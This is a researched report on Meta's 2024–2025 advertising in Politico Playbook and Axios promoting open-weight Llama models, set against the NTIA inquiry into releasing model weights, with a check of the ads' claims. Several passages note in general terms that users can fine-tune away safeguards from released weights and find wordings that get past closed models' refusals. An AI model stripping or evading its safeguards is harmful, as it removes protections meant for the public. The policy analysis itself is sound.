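# Meta's Washington advertising for open-source AI

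## What was Washington deciding about open AI models when Meta advertised?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, paid for messages in publications that Washington policymakers read. It argued that AI models anyone can download, including its own Llama, are good for innovation, the economy and American leadership. This was issue advertising, which aims to sway opinion on a public question rather than sell a product or elect a candidate. The question was whether the US government should stop companies from putting powerful AI models online for anyone to download. The campaign is usually dated to 2023 to 2024, but the messages with a firm date ran in Politico newsletters in November 2024 and January 2025. By then, a federal agency had studied the question and advised against restrictions for the time being.

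### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very large set of learned numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model's behaviour fits the developer's goal. Training is the expensive part. Anyone who has the finished weights can skip it and adapt the model to new uses, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) explained when it opened an inquiry into the subject. NTIA is the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.

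The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, and customers use the model through a website or a paid connection to their own software. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer withholds everything else. Meta calls Llama "open source AI", but the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for the term, disputes that description.

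NTIA described the consequences of releasing a model's weights in its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own data. They might teach it a neglected language, or train away the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests and share the altered copy. The developer cannot see any of this because the model runs on machines it has no access to, and it cannot take the weights back. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can remove the file, but people who already have a copy can still share it elsewhere. The developer's lack of access also benefits users, since a bank or a clinic can run the model on its own computers without sending customers' data to anyone.

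Users regularly find wordings that get past the safeguards on closed models too. The operator of a closed model can respond by screening what people send and strengthening the model against those wordings, but NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. Meta (2024) largely agreed in its own submission to the inquiry, writing that the provider of an open model cannot issue patches as it could for ordinary software. It added that it knew of no technical means of regaining control over released weights that determined, well-resourced actors could not overcome. The developer of an open model therefore has to rely on what it decides before release, including how much to test, whether to publish at all, and what the licence forbids. NTIA noted that licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

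### Llama from restricted release to Llama 3.1

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced its first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had to apply for access, Meta would decide case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, traces this caution to Galactica, a chatbot for scientific texts that Meta had put online in November 2022. Galactica cited research papers that did not exist, on topics such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism.

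The restrictions on LLaMA held for about a week. On 3 March somebody uploaded the model to the forum 4chan as a torrent, which let users share it directly with one another, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried it, but copies kept spreading.

The leak also showed Meta how many people wanted Llama. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told Goldman that developers wrote in asking the company to open the model properly. Executives argued about it in weekly calls. Meta was behind its rivals, and those in favour thought outside developers would improve Llama faster and more cheaply than the company could alone. Those against asked how Meta would ever charge for something it had given away, and what would happen in court if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,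 made the decision, and on 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) released Llama 2 "free for research and commercial use". It did not release the training data, and it restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Goldman thinks this restriction was aimed at Meta's largest competitors.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Goldman reports that the largest version matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. This made the policy question more consequential, because a limit on downloadable models would have applied to one of the strongest models in existence by the summer of 2024, rather than just to systems that trailed the leaders, as in early 2023.

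### Why a free model suited Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a good free model threatens their income. Meta earns its money from advertising on its social networks, so it loses few sales by giving Llama away. In a July 2024 blog post that Goldman quotes, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers.

That explains why Meta could give the model away at little cost once it existed, but not why it would spend so heavily on building it, with capital expenditure for 2024 heading for as much as $40 billion. Part of the reason is Meta's experience with Apple and Google, which control the app stores it uses to reach phone users and whose rules it has resented for years. Zuckerberg did not want to build the next generation of products on a competitor's AI. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks,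 told Goldman that the logic was to make the model a commodity, because no rival can own the market if a good model is free.

Meta also benefits from the work outsiders do on its open models. While Llama 3 was still in training, Zuckerberg told investors that the company opens its "general infrastructure" and keeps its products proprietary, VentureBeat reported. He said outside scrutiny makes the software safer and cheaper to run. Lower running costs matter a good deal to a company that puts the model inside apps with billions of users. And if developers build on Llama, their tools and improvements will fit Meta's systems first. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, told Goldman in late 2024 that more than 90% of the open models in use derived from Llama.

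Observers disagreed about whether openness made business sense for Meta. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, called Meta's gain from it "the big puzzle" and thought it hard to justify on economic grounds alone. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst who covers Meta at Wolfe Research, called the decision "a stroke of genius" and expected later revenue from subscriptions, advertising and business messaging. As of November 2024 that revenue was still a forecast, but the strategic motive is clear enough. NTIA also wrote that a company may release an open model to gain a head start, and that some commentators think large technology firms embrace open source to entrench themselves by setting the standards and drawing on unpaid contributors. The firms that build on Llama could therefore compete with one another, as Meta promised Washington, while all depending on Meta's model.

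Meta's commercial motive helps explain why it would pay to advertise the argument, though it doesn't make the argument false. A federal limit on releasing weights would have ruined Meta's plan without affecting the sellers of closed models.

### From the senators' letter to the NTIA report

The leak first brought pressure from Congress. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Zuckerberg how Meta had weighed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The senators conceded much of the case for openness. They wrote that outsiders who can examine a model find flaws and fixes, and that open AI can keep a few corporations from dominating the field.

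The senators complained that a released model stays available to criminals for good, while a company that runs a closed model can adapt to abuse. They added that LLaMA refused too few requests. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT declined and LLaMA wrote it. The senators thought that Meta should have expected the leak and that it had apparently made no "meaningful risk assessment". They asked whether Meta had any guidelines for deciding that a model should not be public.

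The letter was not binding, but its timing made it more significant. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Six weeks after receiving it, Meta released Llama 2 on far looser terms than those of the model the senators had complained about.

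On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on powerful models with widely available weights. The order acknowledged both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. The section called for policy recommendations but did not limit releases.

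NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, opened the inquiry on 21 February 2024. It set a deadline of 27 March for comments and received 332. The subject was narrower than open AI in general, because the order concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many capable open-weight models are smaller than that. The smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, would have fallen outside that definition.

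Meta argued in its submission that restrictions would hurt the United States more than they protected it. It said small firms and researchers who could never afford to train a model can build on a free one. If American companies could not release their models, Meta argued, developers abroad would build on someone else's, and the United States would lose its chance to set the world's standard. Meta cited the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which Washington later largely rolled back. It also said closed models create an "illusion of security" because their weights can be stolen or leaked, and then only the developer knows enough to limit the damage, whereas thousands of outsiders have already examined an open model.

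Some of Meta's arguments were stronger than others. To show that open models were catching up with closed ones, Meta pointed out that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but this was an easy comparison because OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Llama 3.1, released four months later, was much better evidence. The argument from theft supports guarding closed weights more carefully at least as well as it supports publishing them. Meta also left itself room to keep some models closed. It wrote that not every model should be open, that it had withheld a voice generator, Audiobox, because of the risk of impersonation, and that releasing a model might sometimes make no business sense.

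Supporters of restrictions based their case on a fact Meta had conceded, that nobody can recall a model once it is released. They told NTIA that limits could keep the most dangerous abilities from criminals and from rival states that would otherwise build on American work. Not all critics wanted to end open release. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who later became a large funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he was not against open models but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

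The two camps disagreed partly about what to compare an open model with. Meta asked NTIA to count only marginal risk, the extra danger that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. Meta saw little added danger in phishing, for example, because criminals were sending fraudulent emails to steal passwords long before language models existed. NTIA adopted the approach and made it stricter, counting only risks beyond those of open models already in circulation. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

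By this test the evidence in 2024 was thin. NTIA judged that no current model, open or closed, gave more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could find on the internet. It called the added risk in cybersecurity unclear. In July it concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict the weights of open models "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act, if necessary by limiting access. NTIA's press release of 30 July 2024 was more favourable to open models than the report, with a headline that described the agency as supporting them "to promote AI innovation".

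NTIA admitted a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof of danger may come only after a release that nobody can undo. Open models tend to match the best closed ones within months or years, so NTIA's partial remedy was to measure that lag and watch the closed models for early warning. This works only if the government looks closely and acts before open models catch up. Meta had won for the moment, but on terms that a later administration could revisit.

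The dated newsletter messages appeared just after Donald Trump won the presidency, when Goldman saw mixed signs about where policy on open models was heading. On 1 November 2024 Reuters had reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, which could turn an economic nationalist against open release. But the incoming vice president, JD Vance, had spoken in favour of open-source AI, and Elon Musk's company xAI had released its chatbot Grok openly.

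Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, in an order published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to preview powerful new models up to 30 days before release, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. For open-weight developers that take part, the preview is the last period in which a federal warning could keep the weights from the public.

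## What did the ads say, and where and when did they run?

The earliest confirmed date for any of Meta's ads for open source AI is Sunday 24 November 2024, when the company sponsored Playbook, a daily email from the political news organisation Politico about who is doing what in Washington. Politico bills Playbook as "the unofficial guide to official Washington", so Meta could expect congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and political reporters to see its name. The sponsor's name appears at the top of the email, and its sponsored message, in this case labelled "A message from Meta", runs between the news items.

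There are copies of five Playbook editions with Meta's messages on open source AI, one sponsored article on the news site Axios, and two versions of a campaign page on Meta's website.

| Date | Medium | Likely readers | Main line | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 November and, almost certainly, 9 December 2024 | Playbook | Political Washington | Open source AI helps more people "build amazing things" | No named user |
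| 9 January 2025 | Playbook PM, the afternoon edition | Political Washington | "Available to all, not just the few" | Zauron Labs, a radiology start-up |
| 10 January 2025 | Playbook | Political Washington | The same | WriteSea, a job-search start-up |
| 11 January 2025 | Playbook | Political Washington | The same | Zauron Labs and WriteSea |
| Undated, probably first half of 2025 | Axios sponsored article | Policymakers and business readers | Open source AI sustains American leadership | WriteSea |
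| November 2024 or later | Meta's campaign page | Anyone who clicked through | AI as a community garden | Thirteen users, including both start-ups |
| After Meta's LlamaCon 2025 conference | Later campaign page | The same | "Equal access"; "breakthroughs, built here" | No named user |

### The Playbook messages

Meta placed two texts in the November edition, Stokols's *Allies and execs ponder how to work with Trump* (2024). The first began, "Open source AI helps more people build amazing things." Meta then said that its AI was available to all, and that small businesses, start-ups, students and researchers could download its models and build with them at no cost. In the second, at the foot of the email, Meta repeated the offer and added that "when AI models are available to all, everyone benefits." Both texts ended with an invitation to learn more about open source AI.

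The first text ran again in Bade and Daniels's *How Tulsi Gabbard is planning to fight* (2024), on a Monday in December, probably the 9th. The edition refers to the New York Mets' new $765 million contract with the baseball player Juan Soto, which was first reported on the evening of 8 December.

By January Meta had rewritten the messages around particular users of Llama. On the afternoon of 9 January 2025, in Okun's *Washington remembers Jimmy Carter* (2025), Meta told readers that Llama was free to use and that Zauron Labs had worked with universities to build "a spellchecker for radiologists" with it. Meta said the tool would give radiologists more ways to reduce a 4% error rate across 3 billion imaging exams a year. The ad in the next morning's edition, Daniels and Wren's *Trump's last legal tangle* (2025), opened with the same line but featured a different start-up, WriteSea, which had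 used Llama to build a tool that helps people write résumés, practise interviews and learn to negotiate a salary, "like a personal career coach". On 11 January Meta ran both stories in Lippman's *Kamala Harris' zombie fundraising* (2025).

Meta paid to put its case for Llama in emails that also carried news of the handover of power, and some of their readers were about to take jobs in the new administration. On 9 January, a few items below the Zauron Labs text, Okun passed on a report that the Biden administration was rushing out rules on where American AI chips could go. In the 11 January edition, Lippman relayed a scoop that Zuckerberg had met Trump the day before at Mar-a-Lago, the president-elect's Florida estate.

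Meta was also the named sponsor of two other morning editions that week, Daniels's *Senate and House GOP battle for Trump's favor* (2025) on 7 January and Wren's *Jimmy Carter's final accord* (2025) on 9 January. Their ads were probably part of the same run, but Meta's sponsorship alone doesn't show that they were about open-source AI. Meta had other causes to promote in Washington, and Meta's Instagram sponsored the 30 November edition, Mason's *The Resistance 2.0 looks different* (2024).

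Other sponsors' bookings limit how long each of Meta's runs could have lasted. The National Association of Realtors sponsored the 5 January edition, Khardori's *The long tail of Jan. 6* (2025), and the National Retail Federation sponsored the 16 January edition, Wren's *The 'tech-industrial complex' comes to Washington* (2025), so an unbroken January run could have lasted ten days at most. In November, two banking associations sponsored the edition a week before Meta's first confirmed one, Allison's *Heritage comes out of the bunker* (2024). That rules out an unbroken run from before 17 November, but Meta may have bought space earlier in the year or in other newsletters.

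All of these texts come from blogs that republish Politico's emails, and no copy has turned up on Politico's own site. The wording is probably reliable, since a second blog's copy of the Stokols edition has the same opening text. Meta also placed two image ads in each of the morning editions of 24 November, 10 January and 11 January, but the blogs preserve only the words "Advertisement Image" in their place, so any account of what Meta told Playbook's readers can cover only the text.

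### The Axios article and the campaign pages

Meta's sponsored article on Axios, *AI for all*, is much longer than the newsletter messages and has a more national theme. Meta promises "American economic opportunity" in the full headline, and in the first sentence describes open source AI as essential to the country's continued leadership in the global economy. It cites several figures in support, including projected growth in agricultural AI from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $4.7 billion by 2028, and about 6% higher employment growth over five years at firms that adopt AI. The article features WriteSea again, this time at length, and quotes its founder, Brandon Mitchell, who gave cost, the developer community and data security as his reasons for choosing models like Llama.

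Meta's article is undated, but in it Meta wrote that Llama had passed 1 billion downloads. On the later version of its campaign page, Meta gave a figure of more than 1.2 billion and linked to a debrief from LlamaCon 2025, its first conference for Llama developers. If Meta kept its figures current, the article is slightly older than that version of the page. Meta had also begun to write of "equal" access in both places, which suggests they date from around the same time. The first half of 2025 is a reasonable but uncertain estimate, since companies often leave old figures in place. That would place the article after the Playbook messages and outside 2023 to 2024, when the campaign is supposed to have run.

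Meta's earlier campaign page, *Open source AI*, connects the newsletter stories to the rest of the argument. It compares open source AI to a community garden where the company provides the ground (the model), anyone may plant and harvest what they like, and the garden improves as more people tend it. The comparison presents Meta as a host rather than a seller. It also leaves out that Meta sets the rules for Llama through the licence.

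Below the garden, the page lists users, including WriteSea, Zauron Labs (with its university partner, UT Health San Antonio), the Mayo Clinic, the cancer centre City of Hope, a study aid for African school pupils, and chatbot companies in South Korea and Japan. One entry, a UNESCO translation tool, runs on a different Meta model, so "open source AI" on this page meant more than Llama. Only three of the first nine stories are labelled "US". The page links to a Meta blog post from November 2024, so this version dates from that month or later, although Meta may have put up an earlier one.

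Meta rewrote the page in 2025 with a narrower geographic focus. In the new slogan, Meta invited visitors to "discover breakthroughs, built here", and one of the linked posts was about Llama and economic growth in the United States.

### How the ads persuade

In its Playbook ads, Meta said almost nothing about the technology except that Llama is free and anyone can download it. It described people who had used the model, such as a radiologist who misses fewer errors or a job seeker with a better résumé. It also compared Llama to a spellchecker and a career coach, which made the product sound familiar and rather modest. Choosing jobs as a subject was shrewd, because many people expect AI to put them out of work and Meta presented it as a tool for finding work.

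The Zauron Labs message cites 3 billion exams and a 4 per cent error rate. Together, these imply 120 million errors, a total the message doesn't state, and they describe medical imaging in general rather than the start-up's own work. Meta hedged its claims about the tool, saying that radiologists have "more ways to reduce" the error rate and that the tool is "potentially" improving outcomes. A hurried reader is still likely to associate the small company with millions of patients.

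Meta never told Playbook's readers who "the few" were. On the campaign page, Zuckerberg warned against power "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", and anyone who followed AI in late 2024 could take that to mean OpenAI or Google. The phrase "the few" put Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, on the side of everyone else. It also suited its audience, because Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, two of Meta's critics in Congress, had already conceded this point in their letter about LLaMA.

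The line "When AI models are available to all, everyone benefits" assumes the point the senators disputed, since "all" includes fraudsters. None of the surviving newsletter texts mentions misuse. On the campaign page, which Playbook readers had to click through to see, Meta did address safety, arguing that a larger community of developers finds and fixes problems faster. It was also more open there about its motives, explaining under the heading "Making AI openly available benefits everyone, including Meta" that it wanted access to the best technology without being locked into a competitor's system.

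Meta named no bill or agency in any of the surviving texts. The closest it came to a request was a sentence near the end of the Axios article saying that governments have a role in "supporting AI innovation among businesses". This is unusual for issue advertising, and Meta was far more direct on another issue. In December 2023, Instagram ran a full-page ad in the Wall Street Journal saying it wanted to work with Congress on a federal law about teenagers' app downloads, as Sternlicht reported in *Instagram launched a major campaign to champion parent control over app downloads* (2023).

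The most likely explanation is that Meta needed no new law on AI. NTIA had advised against restricting open models four months before the first confirmed ad, and Meta wanted the next administration to leave things as they were. Meta would have gained little by naming a restriction that nobody had yet proposed to the incoming government. It would benefit more if officials already associated open models with helping radiologists by the time somebody did propose one. This is an inference from the ads' timing and wording, as no Meta document setting out the strategy has emerged.

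Meta changed its pitch for the same WriteSea product from individual opportunity in Playbook to the national economy in the Axios article. In Playbook, the company helps "people" find "their dream job". In the Axios article, it is a small business in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that is "putting more Americans back to work", and its tool finds them a job in half the usual time.

Meta had the patriotic argument ready well before that. In the month of the first Playbook message, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced on the company's website that Llama was available to American agencies and contractors working on national security. Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) tied open models to the global race for AI leadership. None of this appears in the newsletter texts. Perhaps Meta thought a start-up would appeal more to the newsletter's readers than a defence contractor,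 or perhaps the missing images conveyed the patriotic argument.

### Television, print and a misleading invoice

No television or print ad by Meta for open source AI has come to light, nor has a press report of one, although accounts of the campaign usually say it included both. The closest thing in a newspaper is an opinion piece that Zuckerberg published in the Wall Street Journal in the summer of 2026, long after the period in question. It was part of what Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) called a "coordinated media blitz".

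American broadcasters must publish their records of political and issue advertising in the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) political file. Among them is Sinclair Broadcast Group's *Official Billing Invoice* (2024) for KEYE, its television station in Austin, Texas. It charged Meta $11,490 for 27 spots of 30 seconds each between 29 January and 4 February 2024. Most ran around the news, and a single spot in *60 Minutes* cost $3,500. Sinclair had billed $7,990 for another 26 spots the week before. Bully Pulpit Interactive, a Washington agency, placed the order. The advertiser, agency and dates all fit a Meta campaign for open source AI in 2023 and 2024, so at first sight these records look like evidence of it.

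Sinclair did not record the ad's subject, only the product code "META/YWB/2" and an identification number for the recording. *Invoice* (2024), from the New Orleans station WUPL, lists the same number and the letters "YWB" for a run from 22 January to 4 February. So Meta was showing the same ad in several cities, and "YWB" was its name for the project.

The letters most likely stand for "youth well-being". According to Sternlicht, Instagram's December 2023 newspaper ad was part of a campaign that also included television commercials and called for a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloads an app. Zuckerberg made the same case in testimony at a Senate hearing on child safety on 31 January 2024, in the middle of the run, according to Meta's *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences* (2024). NTIA opened its inquiry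 into open models on 21 February, more than two weeks after the last of these spots ran.

None of these documents spells out the abbreviation, so its meaning is not certain. But all the evidence suggests that it relates to teenagers rather than AI, so the Austin and New Orleans spots should not count as advertising for open source AI.

The Washington station WTTG uploaded a Meta contract, an invoice and disclosure forms to the FCC's *Political Files* between 29 January and 1 February 2024. The dates match the youth campaign, but the document titles don't state a subject. No Meta filing has surfaced for three other Washington stations, WUSA, WJLA and WRC. This is weak evidence that Meta didn't advertise on those stations, and ads on streaming services would not appear in a broadcaster's file.

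The Instagram campaign may explain where the usual description came from. It ran on television and in print from late 2023 into early 2024, and it addressed Congress. Someone who knew of it and later saw the Playbook messages could easily have confused the two. Nobody has documented such a mix-up, but it would explain both the dates and the media.

It is unknown whether Meta also used radio or billboards, or ran the messages on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on its own networks, could show whether they ran there. Meta's spending on the campaign is also unknown. The $10 million reported in Axios' *Open source AI backers launch $10 million ad campaign* (2025) was the budget of a separate organization, the Open Source AI Foundation. The Facebook ads described in Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* came from the American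 Edge Project, which Meta had funded but which advertised under its own name.

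## Do the advertisements' claims hold up?

Meta's ads were right that an American start-up, student or researcher could download Llama for free and build a product on it. Meta also made larger claims: that Llama is open source, that open models bring better medicine and more jobs, and that openness makes AI safer and keeps the United States ahead. There is no known published rebuttal of the ads. The critics who disputed these claims were responding to Meta's general position, usually its licence or something one of its executives had written.

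### "Open source" and "available to all"

An open source licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or against any field of work. Llama 2's licence did both, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. The organisation asked Meta to correct its use of the term "open source".

Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Meta counted users in the month before Llama 2 was released, so a start-up that passed the limit later would have kept its rights to that version. The clause affected very few firms, but some of them competed directly with Meta. Robison (2023) noted in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that Snapchat had reached 750 million users and that forecasters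 expected TikTok to have 834 million that year.

Meta also restricted how people could use the model. Some of the banned uses, such as fraud and terrorism, are already crimes, but others are ordinary work. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, and the Llama 2 policy banned military applications. The Open Source Initiative objects to such bans even when the motive is good, because nobody can know in advance where a technology will be useful. It gives the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, which engineers have used in medical devices, airplanes and rockets.

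Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated two months before the first confirmed ad, still contained the 700 million limit. By then Meta had relaxed a different rule. Llama 2 users could not use the model's output to improve a rival language model, but from Llama 3.1 onwards they could, provided that the new model's name began with "Llama" if they distributed it. With Llama 3.2, Meta also began to withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds them. The restriction covers only the multimodal models, and Europeans may still use products built on them, so the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* overstates it by describing it as shutting everyone in the EU out of the model.

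The Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama fails this test too, because Meta does not disclose that data. Meta's defence mainly addressed this stricter standard. It argued that openness has to be a spectrum because large language models are so costly and complex, and that the few models that meet the definition are not state of the art, according to The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*, which drew on reporting by The Economist.

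That is a reasonable objection to the data requirement, but it doesn't answer the older complaint about discrimination. Meta could have removed the user limit and the banned fields by editing the licence, without disclosing data or retraining a model. Meta itself doesn't answer yes to the question "Are Llama models open source?" and instead calls the terms "a bespoke commercial license".

The label matters in Washington because lawmakers sometimes regulate open source more lightly. The EU's AI Act has exceptions for open-source models, and The Decoder reported that critics suspected Meta of stretching the term to qualify. An official who relied on an ad's use of the term might draft an exemption for open-source models that also covered a model whose owner decides who may use it. Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, worried that developers who build on Llama would be "at the whim"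 of Zuckerberg's goodwill.

Several people who rejected the "open source" label still valued the release. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, said of the Llama models that "we celebrate them" but they are "just not open source". Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was far more open than other leading language models of the previous few years. "Available to all" was nearly true for the small businesses and students Meta addressed in the newsletters, though "available to nearly all, for most purposes" would have been accurate. "Open source" was wrong by the definition most programmers would recognise.

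### Radiology errors and jobs

Meta cited no source for the 4% error rate in its Zauron Labs ad, but the figure has a reputable one. Kal Clark, the radiologist who co-founded the company, gave a range of 3–5% in Meta's *How Open Source AI is Evolving Healthcare* (2025). Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) reports the same range for radiologists' day-to-day work and applies 4% to an estimated 1 billion exams a year to get about 40 million errors, whereas Meta used 3 billion exams. Brady cautions that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious doctors, so even perfect software could not remove them all.

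These figures measure errors by human radiologists. They show that the problem is worth working on, but not that Llama reduces it, and Meta cited no test of Zauron's tool. According to Brady, 60–80% of errors are failures to notice something visible in the image. Software that reads only the written report cannot catch most of these. Meta wrote that Zauron's tool checks images as well as reports and can combine several algorithms, but did not explain which part of the job Llama does.

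Independent tests support Meta's case better than its ads did. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open-weight and closed models could find 397 errors inserted into 120 reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 88% and Meta's Llama 3 found 79%, according to a later review, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The open-weight models took 6 seconds per report, compared with 13 for the closed ones, and ran inside the hospital's network, so no patient data had to leave it.

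A hospital can also fine-tune an open-weight model on its own kind of text. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Peng and colleagues fine-tuned language models including Llama 3, and fine-tuned models beat an unmodified GPT-4. This is evidence for open weights because it depends on being able to alter the model and run it locally.

But the tests were easier than hospital work. Half the reports in Peng's dataset contained errors, according to RSNA, a radiologists' society. When errors are rarer, false alarms matter much more. Suppose a checker catches 79% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct reports (the 10% is only for illustration). If 40 of 1,000 reports contain an error, it would find about 32 of them and raise 96 false alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes this problem in practice, with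 too many false positives when a model checks real reports in a single pass.

The claim that WriteSea's users find a job in half the usual time has less support. Meta gave no source for it in the Axios article, and the figure does not appear in Meta's longer account of the company, *How Organizations Are Using Llama to Solve Industry Challenges* (2025). It is unclear whether WriteSea timed any job searches, whose they were, or what counted as a "traditional" search. People who sign up for a career coach may already be more determined than other applicants. A better résumé can also decide which of two applicants gets a job without increasing the number of Americans in work.

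WriteSea's stronger point is cost. Its chief executive, Brandon Mitchell, told Meta that Llama let the company avoid paying a provider for every request as it grew to more than 100,000 users. That is an advantage of open weights, although WriteSea still has to pay for the computers that run the model. WriteSea's experience doesn't establish Meta's further claim that many small businesses could not have built such products on closed models.

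Meta's claim that firms adopting AI see about 6% higher employment growth probably comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used online résumés to identify employees who were applying AI at publicly traded American companies, and counted the uses each company had for it. Companies that adopt AI already differ from others, so the researchers looked for variation in AI use that had little to do with a company's own plans. They predicted each company's AI use from the firms it usually hired from, since a retailer's AI specialists may later move to an insurer that recruits there.

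On that basis, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised employment growth over the next five years by 6%. A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ, so the figure compares heavier users with lighter ones. Meta misstates it as a comparison of adopters with non-adopters. Hampole and colleagues also found that AI had a muted effect on total demand for labour. Firms that used AI expanded but needed relatively fewer people in the jobs most exposed to it, while firms that did not use it grew more slowly. Some of the 6% may therefore be jobs that would otherwise have gone to other firms.

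The data end in 2023, the year Meta released its first Llama model, and largely leave out generative AI, which produces text or images. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the economists, said in an interview for Murray's *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market* that whether the pattern would hold for such systems was "the million-dollar question." The study did not compare open models with closed ones.

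More recent findings on employment are mixed. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in American payroll data through June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. WriteSea's customers presumably include some of these young workers.

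Meta also supported other claims about open source AI with figures for AI in general, or for something broader. The growth it projected for agriculture covered AI of every kind. In its healthcare post, Meta cited an estimate that better health across communities would add $2.8 trillion to the American economy by 2040, and presented it as evidence that open source AI drives growth. Meta gave Axios readers some figures about open models, including Llama's 1 billion downloads and an unnamed survey in which more than half of organisations reported using open source AI. These figures show that the models are popular, which is some evidence that businesses find them useful, but they do not measure what the economy gained.

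### Whether more eyes make AI safer

Meta argues that "more eyes mean better AI" because more developers review the code. This safety argument comes from ordinary software, where a programmer can read the source code, trace a fault to particular lines and propose a correction that users install as an update.

Llama's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and nobody can read through these billions of numbers to find the ones that lead it to write a fraudulent letter. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says that source code is the main thing to examine in traditional software, but that AI systems also depend heavily on data. Because Meta does not release its training data, outsiders also cannot trace a fault to the text that caused it.

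Researchers who have a model's weights on their own machines can question it thousands of times without the developer cutting them off. They can also retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or measure what happens inside it as it answers. With a closed model, they can do only what the developer permits. So Meta had a fair point about finding problems. Its claim about fixing them was much weaker, since it had already told NTIA that it could not patch a released model like ordinary software. Meta can correct the next version, but fraudsters can keep using the old one.

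Misuse of open-weight models is also hard to count. Meta confirms in its FAQ that it has no record of what people do with downloaded copies of Llama, so it cannot look for abuse there as the developer of a closed model can. Reports of misuse from 2025 and 2026 therefore probably miss more cases involving open-weight models than closed ones, and a short list of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is small.

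NTIA's finding that open models added little danger was about the models of 2024. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders may have only about three months to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

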